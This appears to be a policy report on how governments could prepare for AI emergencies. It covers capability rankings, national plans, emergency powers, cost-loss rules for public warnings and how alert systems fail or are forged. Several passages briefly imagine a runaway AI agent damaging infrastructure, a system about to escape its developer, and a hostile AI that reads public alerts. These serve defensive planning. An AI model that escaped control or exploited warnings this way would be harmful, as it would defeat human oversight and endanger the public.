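| Do no harm: it helps at operational cost alone | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | Passes |
| Decisive only: it changes the outcome | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | Fails, because a message cannot restore payments |
| Load-bearing: it helps and has no substitute | N = 1, E ≥ 2 | Fails, because others could inform people |
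| Worst case: as load-bearing, in the severest scenarios only | N = 1, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | Fails on both necessity and severity |

A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes. If "inform the public" passed the no-regret rule in 21 of 28 scenarios, it would score 0.75. The government then compares the scores and prepares the highest-scoring capabilities first, starting with those it cannot improvise.

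Mengesha and colleagues have so far rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves, so their ranking is illustrative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. This is unsurprising because coordination helps a little in almost any crisis, and the no-regret rule requires little more. When the team counted only decisive capabilities, mobilising institutions scored 0.04, or about one scenario in 28, while containing a deployed system rose to 0.32, the highest score under that rule.

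Past crises provide better evidence for coordination. Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, studied the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, and found that governments built their response networks during each crisis, although they could have done so beforehand. A government could now name a lead institution for each kind of AI emergency and check that institution's contacts with companies and foreign regulators, both at very little cost.

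The pilot found that governments would have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios also required 12 of them at once, so a government with most of them might still fail. These figures are based on a few raters' judgements about things no state has ever done, and could easily change with more raters.

Even a complete matrix would count every scenario equally, so whoever chooses the scenarios would have a large influence on the result. The method also covers what a government should have ready but not when to use it, so someone still has to write the triggers.

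### What governments have

Britain's national risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, one that builds over years rather than occurring as a single event. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with a likelihood below one in 100,000 years. An AI system capable of causing a catastrophe might go from speculative to real within two years, so these limits suit AI less well than they suit floods, which have long records.

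Britain's risk register does include cyberattacks, power failures and pandemics, and plans for these would be useful if AI were the cause. In 2026 the government also assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and, for the first time, brought in a team to challenge the findings. Mengesha and colleagues consider this assessment Britain's only current route to preparing for a sudden AI emergency. But nobody in government has the job of working out which capabilities such an emergency would require.

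The United States has a plan for an extreme cyberattack, though not for AI specifically. Newsweek reported in late November 2026 that the country had plans for a "black"-level attack, which is level 5 on the American severity scale, according to the Greek business daily Oikonomikos Tachydromos. The plan dates from 2016. The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) is a draft revision that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) opened to public comment until February 2025. The Greek paper still described it as a draft 21 months later.

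Under the draft, CISA helps victims protect their systems, the Justice Department and the FBI pursue the attackers, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. A private company normally runs its own recovery. For incidents at level 3 or above, agencies may form a group to coordinate operations, while a White House group handles policy, considers public messaging and coordinates communications "as necessary".

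A runaway AI agent could qualify as a cyber incident, because the definition covers anything on a network that endangers computers or the infrastructure they control, and doesn't require a human attacker. But the plan applies only to the cyber part of an incident. If an attack cut off a city's water, CISA would help the utility with its computers, while FEMA's system and state and local authorities would be responsible for getting drinking water to residents. The plan is also voluntary outside the federal government, and it describes itself as a flexible framework rather than step-by-step instructions.

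Its trigger has worked poorly in the past. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland*, published by the US Army War College, examined three cyber incidents with nationwide effects. Two never met the threshold for a "significant" incident, so no coordination group was required, and this badly hampered the response. An AI incident that did slight damage to each of thousands of organisations could also fall below the threshold. A separate rating for control would help, since officials could convene a group whenever control was unknown.

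American cyber planning is moving towards specific threats. CISA's strategy of 26 October 2026 gives lower priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. The agency will concentrate on known adversaries and on infrastructure whose failure would do the most harm. Protecting that infrastructure is useful whatever the threat, and CISA also promises better emergency communications. Focusing on known adversaries suits AI less well, since the first large incident may involve an unfamiliar adversary or none. The strategy does not bind FEMA, whose local planners can keep preparing for the effects of a disaster regardless of its cause.

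Other countries' plans are harder to judge. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for spotting AI risks, but only around 40% had such arrangements for responding to incidents, coordinating in an emergency, restoring systems and reviewing what went wrong. Seven had them for sharing warnings across borders and holding joint exercises.

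Nearly 40% of the countries had stable arrangements for communicating about risk, but the assessors scored this together with public participation, media oversight and AI literacy, so a country could score well by teaching schoolchildren about chatbots while having no way to tell them what to do in an emergency. Because the assessors worked from public documents, they also gave credit for plans that might fail and missed any effective plans that were secret. They warn against treating the results as a ranking. Since 13 of the 24 countries were rich, and rich countries did better overall, the proportion of all countries with a working response system is probably lower than in this sample.

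### What the companies are planning

AI companies have begun to plan for the aftermath of a disaster, including the political response. In October 2026 Axios reported that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers were privately working through scenarios in which a rogue AI system damages banking, communications, power or water. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that one focus is how to "educate" Congress after a major incident. The planners expect Congress to try to slow or halt AI development, but think it would have difficulty doing so. OpenAI told Axios that its exercises cover a range of possible scenarios, which it does not regard as inevitable.

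Legislators would need technical advice after an AI disaster, and the people who built the system would know most about it. But they would also have a lot of money at stake in what Congress decided. If legislators have no independent experts to call, the company responsible for the disaster could become their main source of advice on whether to restrict it. Governments could reduce this problem by arranging now for outside investigators to have access to a company's records within hours of an incident.

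The public would benefit more from routine preparations. An emergency manager needs a phone number that someone at the company answers at night, and a list of the hospitals and utilities that would lose a service if the company switched off its models. Companies could share both without revealing anything about their political strategy.

### Emergency powers

A plan may call for actions that are illegal in normal times, and without clear emergency powers officials would have to wait or break the law. The main argument for these powers is speed. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, and many legislatures could not pass a law in that time even if they were sitting. If a company refused to suspend a dangerous system, or disputed the danger, officials would need the authority to order the suspension. Phone and electricity companies would also want a lawful order before cutting off their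 customers.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, accepts that an AI emergency could justify such powers but worries that fear will make them routine. It cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity and another 46% thought this significantly or moderately likely. Many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A governor who declares one may be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property.

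Cato's evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's governor relied on a 1945 law that allowed indefinite extensions until the state's supreme court struck it down. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and Kentucky and Ohio adopted limits of their own. All of this came after governors had used the powers, when opinions had already split along party lines. Cato wants states to set the rules for AI beforehand:

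- The trigger should be objective, such as a finding by technical experts independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a company's internal warning would not be enough.
- A declaration should lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short period, for example 14 days.
- Powers should expire on a fixed date, and each renewal should need a new vote and new evidence. The law should list which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as taking property or suspending unrelated laws.

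The requirement for legislative approval is easy to accept, since a governor could still act for two weeks without it. The objective trigger is harder to accept. Cato maintains that its reforms would not stop a governor from responding in the first hours of a real crisis, but that depends on what the experts have to find. They could confirm within minutes that a power grid is down, but confirming that an AI system brought it down could take much longer.

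Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 avoids this problem by defining an emergency by its effects, such as loss of life or disruption to communications or to supplies of money, food, water or energy. Ministers can therefore act before anyone knows the cause. Their regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does, though ministers can make new ones. An American state could copy this approach and require the independent technical finding only for renewals, when experts would have had time to investigate.

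An emergency trigger based on effects cannot work before anything has happened. A developer might discover that its system is about to escape, and would then have the only evidence. Cato is right that a company's word should not be enough to activate sweeping powers, particularly because a company might exaggerate a danger to hurt a competitor. But a rule that requires independent scrutiny works only if independent experts are available the same day. A state that adopts Cato's trigger without funding such a team would in practice have no power to act before the harm.

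Excluding property powers creates a similar difficulty, because a privately owned data centre may be what officials most need to control. A narrower power to order particular computers stopped for 72 hours, with compensation and a prompt court hearing, would meet most of Cato's concern. But a governor could use it only within the state, and the computers might be elsewhere. Federal powers would be the important ones for a system spread across the country, and no single government would have enough power over one spread across the world.

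Time limits on emergency powers are especially valuable in AI emergencies because nobody may be able to confirm that the emergency is over. Officials could always argue, perhaps sincerely, for keeping their powers a little longer because a copy of a hostile system might have survived. A fixed expiry date would require them to persuade a legislature to approve each renewal, using whatever evidence they had gathered since the last vote.

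## Deciding when to warn the public

Officials who wait for certainty about an AI emergency will warn people too late, but if they pass on every suspicious signal, people will lose working days and may lose patience. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding when to warn, and its arithmetic works just as well for AI, though many of the necessary numbers are missing.

### The cost-loss rule

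Let p be the probability of the event, C the cost of acting on a warning, and L the loss that acting would avoid. If officials warn and people act, society bears C whether or not the event happens. If officials stay silent, society's expected loss is p × L. Warning therefore has the lower expected cost when p is greater than C/L.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. It prices an hour's work by six villagers at $60 and the three sheep a wolf might take at $600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely. As many as nine in ten of his warnings could then be false alarms, and he would still be serving the village well.

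L covers only the damage that people could prevent by acting, which may be much less than the total damage. For households, L was close to zero in the attack on Hugging Face, so no probability would have justified an alert. An expert's prediction of a major incident within a year wouldn't justify one either, unless it comes with something for people to do.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose an AI-aided attack that cuts power and card payments across a region has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any week. A detector catches 90% of these attacks, but it also fires in 1% of quiet weeks. Over 100,000 weeks, the results would on average be:

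| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector fires | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Detector stays silent | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

When the detector fires, the chance of a real attack is 90 in 1,089, or about 8%. The detector catches 90% of attacks, but attacks are so rare that a 1% error rate in weeks without one produces far more false alarms than true ones.

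Suppose that acting on the warning costs $50 million and avoids a loss of $5 billion. The threshold is then 1%, so officials should warn the public after an alarm, although about 11 in 12 of their warnings will be false. Staying silent after an alarm would cost about $413 million on average, about eight times the cost of warning. Without an alarm, the chance of an attack is only about 1 in 10,000, so officials should not issue a warning.

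The public would hear a warning about every 21 months, but a correct one only about every 21 years. An official could therefore follow the rule perfectly for a decade and seem incompetent the whole time.

The cost of acting depends heavily on what officials ask people to do. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values this time at $2.7 billion, or about $11.50 an hour. At that rate, $50 million would pay for about four million people to spend an hour filling bottles and charging phones. Asking a country of 60 million to stay at home for an eight-hour working day would cost about $5.5 billion. That is more than the loss in the example, so the rule would never support it.

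### Hoarding and lost trust

A warning can also cause panic buying, which raises C. It also reduces L, because people who reach the shops late can no longer protect themselves. In the example, the added cost alone would not matter much, since C could rise to about $410 million before warning became the wrong choice. But if panic buying added $150 million to C and halved L, the threshold would rise to 8%, almost exactly the chance that the alarm is real.

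The cost of lost trust is harder to estimate because it arises later, when people ignore the next warning. If everyone complied, the warnings in the example would save about $206 million a year. A false alarm that made 10% of people ignore warnings for two years would cost about $41 million more, which would raise the threshold from 1% to about 1.8%. If a false alarm made everyone ignore warnings for two years, officials would do slightly better not to warn.

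That last result needs careful interpretation, because staying quiet to preserve the public's trust is worthwhile only if officials will later have a stronger signal on which to base a warning. The detector in the example gives only one strength of alarm, so an official who always stayed quiet to preserve trust would never issue a warning.

Roulston and Smith modelled signals of varying strength and assumed that people comply more when officials set a higher threshold for warning. They used a C/L of 1%, as in the example. When strong signals were common and people were moderately intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold was about 30%. Using it cut expected costs by more than half and, under their formula, raised compliance from about 40% to 79%. When strong signals were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cut costs by less than 5%. Strong advance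 signals of an AI emergency will probably be rare too, so officials might gain little by waiting for them. Roulston and Smith acknowledged that the relationship between false alarms and compliance was poorly understood, and researchers have debated it ever since.

### Do false alarms dull the response?

The best evidence on the effect of false alarms comes from tornadoes in the United States, where about three in four warnings are false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). Other things being equal, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. Simmons and Sutter did not observe what people did after a warning, so they inferred from the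 casualties that people had stopped responding.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by phone within weeks of 17 tornado events or warnings between 2008 and 2010. If a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. But only 11% of the households sampled responded, and the team urged significant caution about the result.

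*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings, based on four online surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The actual percentage of warnings that were false alarms in a county did not predict whether people reported acting on a warning. People who believed this percentage was higher were slightly more likely to report acting, with the odds rising by about 1% for each percentage point in their estimate.

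The simplest explanation for the disagreement would be that the southeastern surveys could not detect the effect. False-alarm ratios there averaged almost 90%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false, so there was less variation to study. But the published figures are precise enough to make an effect as large as Trainor's unlikely in that region. Other differences probably matter more:

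- Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, Trainor and colleagues asked about a warning a few weeks old, and Lim and colleagues asked about a past tornado that people might remember poorly.
- Trainor's interviews predate the widespread use of phone alerts, which may have changed how people respond.
- A warning counts as false if nobody confirms a tornado. Remote counties may therefore have high ratios partly because fewer people are there to see one, and they may differ from other counties in ways that also affect casualties.

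People's impressions of false alarms are a poor guide to how often they happen. Lim's respondents guessed that 39% of warnings were false, and neither survey team found clear evidence that people in counties with more false alarms believed they had more. Taking shelter may also lead people to believe false alarms are frequent, since someone who goes to the basement at every siren has more chances to notice that nothing happened.

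*False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing for University College London's Warning Research Centre, concludes that a single false alarm usually does not reduce later response if people understand why it happened. It adds that warnings for hazards with many false alarms have become less effective over time at prompting action. *Behavioral Fatigue* cites reports that fewer people evacuated after repeated false alarms for wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides.

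In Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington state, the siren went off falsely eight times in four years, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. The first time, a crew working on the system triggered it by accident, and residents fled in heavy traffic. The mayor later drove to the evacuation site at each alarm and found that nobody else had come. Equipment faults like these, or the mistaken missile alert in Hawaii in 2018, give people a better reason for distrust than a sensible forecast that turned out wrong.

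Failing to warn of an event also damages trust. Nautilus describes an online experiment in which participants spent points on protection over ten simulated seasons. Compared with participants who had more accurate forecasts, those with forecasts prone to false alarms spent less, while those with forecasts prone to missing events spent more, whether or not they had received a warning, because they no longer trusted the all-clear. In a real emergency, that distrust could keep people at home long after the danger had passed.

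Forecasters cannot solve the problem just by warning less often. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters had raised their threshold for tornado warnings although their skill had not improved. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, but his study with Sutter had found that false alarms and shorter notice affected casualties about equally, and concluded that trading one error for the other would not save lives.

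The case for tolerating false alarms is stronger when a missed event could kill many people. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) applied cost-loss reasoning to past records from five volcanoes. The researchers estimate that warnings could have cut losses by 30% to 90%. The highest figure is for Ontake in Japan, where 63 people died in 2014, and it includes the cost of 40 false alarms. It relies on a single eruption and assumes that people would have kept obeying closures throughout those false alarms. The researchers note that the warnings can cost more than doing nothing over short periods, which makes them hard for a politician to defend.

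Frequent, unexplained false alarms probably make people less likely to act on warnings, but the effect looks too small to justify withholding a warning when a catastrophe is a serious possibility. Suppose Trainor's estimate applied to the worked example, in which 92% of warnings are false, compared with about 75% for tornadoes. If 60% of people would have acted at the tornado false-alarm rate, about 52% would act at the higher rate, and the warnings would still be well worth issuing.

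### Why the rule is harder to use for AI

Tornado forecasters can estimate from decades of records how often tornadoes occur and how often their warnings are wrong, but nobody has such records for AI emergencies. If the weekly chance of an attack in the worked example were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the chance of a real attack after an alarm would fall from 8% to 0.9%, just below the threshold, and officials should not issue a warning.

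They may still be able to decide without a good estimate by working backwards from the threshold to the attack rate that would justify a warning. With that detector and those costs, warning is right if such attacks would happen more often than about once in 170 years. Experts who cannot agree on a probability might agree on whether attacks would be that frequent. But the calculation depends on the detector's error rates, which nobody can measure properly without testing it on real emergencies.

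Experts may also read the same signal differently. Suppose three of them put the chance of a real attack at 0.1%, 0.5% and 10%. The simple average is about 3.5%, above the 1% threshold. If officials instead take the geometric mean of the odds, they get about 0.8%, below the threshold. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which studies when to send a doubtful answer for review, judges methods of combining estimates by the extra losses they cause. A method causes extra losses only when its estimate and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Officials can therefore ignore a disagreement if all the estimates are on the same side. Otherwise, the method determines whether the public is warned, so officials should choose it before an emergency, when nobody knows which answer it will give.

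Unlike a storm, an attacker might change course in response to a public warning. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which revisits Pearl Harbor, offers a model of when intelligence analysts should raise an alert. In the model, an alert changes the costs of a crisis but not the chance that the crisis gets worse. However, an adversary who reads the alert could strike before people have prepared, wait until it lapses, or set off detectors repeatedly until the public stops responding. A runaway AI system with internet access could also read it. On the other hand, a warning might deter an attacker who was relying on surprise. Officials need to ask how quickly people could act, because a warning prevents less harm if the attack comes first.

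Developers' statements are hard to rely on because developers can gain from both silence and alarm. An alarm can also advertise how powerful a company's models are. In the worked example, the detector is 90 times as likely to fire in a week with an attack as in a quiet week. If a company were only twice as likely to raise the alarm when the danger was real as when it was not, its announcement would raise the estimated chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500, well short of the threshold. Its reassurances would deserve similar scepticism. Officials would learn much more from the system logs, which is another reason to arrange outside access to them in advance.

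Political arguments about AI could make false alarms more harmful. Hundreds of people in Wellington evacuated before a huge swell in June 2026. It did limited damage, and critics asked whether the authorities had overreacted. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, argue that careful precaution can look exactly like overreaction afterwards. They also describe a New Zealand mayor who refused to join other councils in declaring an emergency over a cyclone that April and suggested the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. They think people in such disputes are more tired of institutions than of warnings.

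AI warnings could easily provoke the same reaction, and there would be less evidence to justify them. In Wellington a buoy had recorded a wave of about ten metres, but if engineers stopped a dangerous AI system in time, the public would see no sign of the danger.

 

Eaves and colleagues recommend publishing a review after each event, and note that California already requires timely, open reports on its emergencies. A review of an AI warning should include the evidence officials had when they decided, with dangerous details removed, so that people can judge the decision by what was knowable at the time.

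### Graded advisories or a single alarm

If officials have only one level of alarm, they must use the same threshold for every precaution. Graded advisories let them ask for easy precautions when the probability of catastrophe is low and reserve disruptive ones for when the evidence is stronger.

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) gives the example of a flood service with yellow, orange and red warnings. Forecasters issue yellow if the water has at least a 50% chance of passing 3 metres, orange at a 25% chance of passing 4 metres, and red at a 20% chance of passing 6 metres. Each threshold depends on how much worse a missed flood is than a false alarm. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. This is another form of the cost-loss rule, in which the penalty for a false alarm is C and the penalty for a miss is L minus the C that people saved by not acting.

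For an AI emergency, the grades could be based on what people need to do. The table extends the worked example with more invented figures. Each row gives the extra cost of a step and the extra loss it would avoid, beyond the steps above it.

| Grade | What people would do | Extra cost | Extra loss avoided | Issue above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Charge phones and fill water bottles | $50 million | $5 billion | 1% |
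| Warning | Stay at home where possible; hospitals postpone routine operations | $500 million | $4 billion | 12.5% |
| Emergency | Close workplaces; move people who depend on powered medical equipment | $3 billion | $5 billion | 60% |

An 8% chance of an attack justifies only the advisory. If officials could only issue an alarm calling for all three steps at once, the threshold would be about 25%, and they would have to stay silent at 8%. People would then get no warning to take even the least burdensome precautions.

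Officials could also publish the probability and let people decide. This would suit a hospital, which has more to lose from a power cut than most households and should act at a lower probability. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite earlier findings that people decide better with probabilities than with a single best guess, though not as well as they could. The main difficulty is that people may treat a low-probability warning as a false alarm when nothing happens. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers hear "5%", find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist. A grade tied to a specific action is easier to follow, and officials can give the probability alongside it for those who want it.

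Graded warnings can produce more messages, and Norwegian municipalities, which receive them for floods and landslides, generally think there are too many. Officials also find it easier to raise a grade than to lower it, because they fear lowering it just before an attack. The United States ran a five-colour terrorism advisory from 2002 to 2011, and it never fell below yellow, the middle level. An advisory that never ends gives people nothing new to act on. The system that replaced it gave each alert an expiry date. AI advisories should have one too, so that they lapse unless officials renew them, as emergency powers should.

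## How alerts reach people, and how they fail

Officials can send a public alert, a message to everyone in an area, by phone, television, radio or siren. The alert has to pass through equipment belonging to several organisations before it reaches anyone. Engineers designed these systems mainly for storms and wars. An AI emergency could disable some of them or leave people unsure whether to believe what they hear.

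### The route of an alert

If an American state wants to tell three counties that card payments are failing, an emergency manager types the message into alerting software, marks the area on a map and picks the channels. The software adds a digital signature, a code that shows who sent the message and that nobody has changed it. The message then goes to the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which FEMA (2023) describes as a centralised, internet-based system for sending authenticated messages over several networks. More than 2,000 federal, state, local and tribal authorities use IPAWS, according to *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), an order from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasters and phone networks.

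From IPAWS the message takes separate routes:

- **Phones.** Mobile companies that take part in Wireless Emergency Alerts broadcast up to 360 characters from masts in the target area. The alert should spill over the boundary by no more than a tenth of a mile, though older phones and those with location services turned off may receive it further away.
- **Television and radio.** About 25,800 broadcasters, cable systems and satellite services belong to the Emergency Alert System. They collect alerts from IPAWS over the internet, but they also monitor one another. When one station broadcasts an alert with its coded tones, the next station's equipment recognises the tones and repeats the message. This "daisy chain" is slower and carries less information, but it doesn't need the internet.
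- **Sirens.** Local authorities usually trigger these themselves. A siren can wake people whose phones are off, but most sirens cannot explain what is wrong.

Phone alerts in most countries use cell broadcast, in which each mast transmits a message once to every compatible phone in range, much as a radio station does. Text messages go to one phone number at a time, so the sender needs a list of numbers, and millions of texts can take hours to get through a busy network. A cell broadcast arrives within seconds, even when the network is too congested for calls, and has its own loud tone. The phone sends nothing back, as FOX43's *No, the Oct. 4 emergency alert test won’t damage devices* (2023) explains, which protects privacy. It also means that officials have to estimate from surveys how many people received an alert.

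Britain launched a cell broadcast system in 2023. Its first national test, that April, reached about 80% of compatible phones, and many customers of one network, Three, received nothing. The government ran a second test in September 2025 and expected it to reach about 87 million phones. Since June 2022, EU law has required member states to be able to warn people through their phones. They may use cell broadcast or something equally effective, and France combines cell broadcast with texts to phones in the affected area. Surveys after Dutch national tests have put their reach at about nine in ten people aged 12 or over. In the United States, the FCC estimated before the October 2023 national phone test that 83% of phones were compatible, which left about one in six unable to receive the alert.

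These percentages are not directly comparable, because the British one is a share of compatible phones and the Dutch one is a share of people. They are also close to the best each system can do. Britain held both its tests on a Sunday afternoon, with the power on and after weeks of publicity.

### Mistakes by the people in charge

On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii falsely warned of an incoming ballistic missile. FCC investigators found that a supervisor at the state's emergency agency had started an unannounced drill at the change of shifts by playing a recording of a mock military warning. The recording included the word "exercise", but also the phrase "this is not a drill", which was not in the agency's script. One officer heard only the second phrase, believed the attack was real and sent a live alert at 8:07 a.m. The software asked him to confirm the alert but did not require a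 colleague's approval. The incoming shift's supervisor had thought the drill was for the outgoing shift, so nobody was properly supervising it.

The agency realised its mistake within minutes and cancelled the alert, which stopped further transmissions but did not notify people who had already received it. Staff had no procedure for correcting a false alert and no correction prepared, and they consulted FEMA about which type of message they could use. They posted a denial on social media at 8:20, but the correction did not reach phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. The state's inquiry blamed poor management controls and software as well as the officer, who had confused drills with real events before.

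The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later analysed Twitter posts about the alert from Hawaii and elsewhere. Before the correction, many users tried to make sense of the alert, pass it on or find out whether it was genuine. Afterwards, some complained that they had not known how to protect themselves, and others said they no longer trusted the authorities. Callers had also jammed the phone lines of Hawaii's emergency management agency, so the obvious way to check the alert had failed too.

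Hawaii responded by requiring two people to send an alert and by preparing a correction in advance. Every alerting authority should copy both measures, which cost very little. A prepared correction would be especially useful in an AI emergency, when officials may have to act on a doubtful signal and then withdraw the warning.

Officials can also send a good alert too late. During the floods around Valencia in October 2024, Spain's cell broadcast system worked, but regional authorities did not use it until 8:11 p.m. More than 220 people died in the region, many of them before the alert. In the Maui wildfire of August 2023, officials never sounded the sirens. The island's emergency chief said he had feared that people would mistake them for a tsunami warning and run inland, towards the fire.

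### Phones that are off and networks that are down

A phone receives a cell broadcast only if it is switched on, compatible and within range of a working mast. In the 2023 American test, masts repeated the message for about 30 minutes, and WTVQ's *Nationwide test of Emergency Alert System scheduled for Oct. 4* notes that a phone switched off throughout would miss it. People may have less time to receive a real alert. According to letters the companies sent to the FCC in 2021, AT&T repeated alerts every minute, T-Mobile repeated a test message every five minutes on its newer networks, and Verizon repeated an alert only once, a minute after the original. A Verizon customer who drove into the danger zone ten minutes later would have missed the alert. The FCC has proposed that every company keep delivering an alert to people who enter the area until the emergency ends.

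Power cuts are more serious because they stop many channels at once. Most masts have batteries, but these usually last hours, not days. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, mobile service got worse over the afternoon, and many people relied on car and battery radios for news. On Maui, the fire and wind had already cut off power and phone service in much of Lahaina, so phone alerts never reached many of the people who most needed them.

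| Channel | What it needs | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cell broadcast | A working mast and a charged, compatible phone | People with older phones or no signal, or whose phones are off |
| Text message | The same, plus a list of numbers and spare network capacity | Many people in a large area, until the queue clears |
| Television | Power at home and at the broadcaster | Anyone not watching, and nearly everyone in a blackout |
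| Radio | A transmitter with backup power and a battery or car radio | Anyone who hasn't turned it on |
| Siren | Power or batteries, and a working control link | People out of earshot or indoors, and those who don't know what it means |

Adding alert channels helps less if they share a weakness. Suppose each of three channels has a 20% chance of failing in an emergency. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.8% of emergencies. If half of each channel's failures come from a power cut that stops all three, they fail together in about 10% of emergencies. Similarly, a single network failure could take out phone alerts, an app and a government website at once.

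### Forged and hijacked alerts

Criminals and pranksters have sent false alerts through real systems for years. The FCC order describes a series of attacks in which intruders took over radio stations' equipment and broadcast genuine alert tones along with an offensive song. Earlier intruders announced a zombie attack and sent cable subscribers a false warning of a radiological hazard. Someone with the same access could have done much more harm with a more believable message than the zombie warning, and an intruder could also block a real alert.

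The FCC had urged stations to improve their security since at least 2020, but the attacks continued into 2026. In June it made three basic precautions compulsory: strong passwords, prompt security updates and a barrier between alerting equipment and the open internet. It estimated the cost at no more than $26 million a year, or about $1,000 per station or system. It declined to require mobile companies to do more against fake phone masts, partly because no commenter supported the idea and an industry group doubted that such an attack could realistically succeed.

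People learn about many alerts from screenshots and videos that others share, and anyone can fake those without breaking into an alerting system.

### The test of 17 November 2026

FEMA and the FCC announced in mid-September that they would test the Emergency Alert System on 17 November at 2:20 p.m. Eastern Time. The law requires a national test at least once every three years. The November test lasted about a minute and went only to television and radio, so it provided no new evidence about how well alerts reach phones.

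It happened to follow a week of problems with American computer systems. Microsoft had an outage from 12 to 14 November, and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights for four hours on the 13th. Several banks, Apple and the National Security Agency also had problems. There was no public evidence of a coordinated attack, and several companies blamed technical faults, including some that arose while they were patching security flaws (Sabin, 2026, *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages*). Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, expects more such disruption as companies use AI to find flaws and hurry to fix them (NBC Palm Springs, 2026, *Social Media Algorithms Fuel Conspiracy Theories Amid Recent Tech Outages*).

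Social media users combined the outages and the test into a prediction that a 90-day blackout would begin on 17 November. One version, reported in Hindustan Times' *‘Blackout’ conspiracy theories spread amid planned emergency alert system test across US* (2026), claimed that hackers would attack everything online and that the internet would then shut down for three months while "an advanced AI system fixes vulnerabilities". This was false, but it sounded plausible because it resembled the true story about patches. Other real events also made the prediction seem credible. *Emergency alert test today is real. A blackout is not* points to a Pentagon programme for keeping bases supplied during disruptions and to a national emergency over the power grid that President Trump had declared in August. IBTimes UK's *November 17 Blackout Panic Goes Global* (2026) adds that people abroad had misread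 European advice on household preparedness as confirmation.

Forgeries made the rumour look official. Briceño's *No evidence that a U.S. blackout is expected Nov. 17* (2026) found that a video of Trump announcing the blackout had been manipulated. Newsroom America's *PolitiFact debunks Nov. 17 blackout claims* (2026) reports that its maker altered footage from 9 November and used it to promote cryptocurrency. A forged post in Trump's name told Americans to store 90 days of supplies and withdraw their cash. Hindustan Times' *Viral social media post falsely claims Trump urged Americans to stock up* reports that the post received millions of views. If many readers had obeyed, they could have caused the shortages and bank runs it predicted.

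FEMA replied on 16 November, the day before the test. It said the test was routine and there was "no secret emergency", according to Hindustan Times' *JD Vance says ‘we don’t see a crisis coming down’*. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said Americans did not need to stockpile for widespread disruption, as PBS News' *Debunking social media posts that claim a 90-day blackout will start* (2026) reports. That was a reasonable answer to the rumour, but FEMA itself recommends keeping several days of food and water, so a hurried reader could easily have seen a contradiction.

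FEMA's answer was clear but late, since the forged video had been circulating for at least two days. The agency also had good reason to expect rumours. Before the 2023 test, some people claimed that the signal would activate particles in vaccinated bodies, and FEMA had already rebutted this on its information page, according to HuffPost's *Conspiracy Theorists Are Freaking Out About A Text Message*. In 2024, someone altered an old news report about an alert test, probably using AI, so that the presenter seemed to announce a real emergency (Williams, 2024, *Warning about impending 'emergency' is manipulated by AI*). Announcing a test gives people an official date to build rumours around, so agencies should publish likely false claims and their answers along with the announcement.

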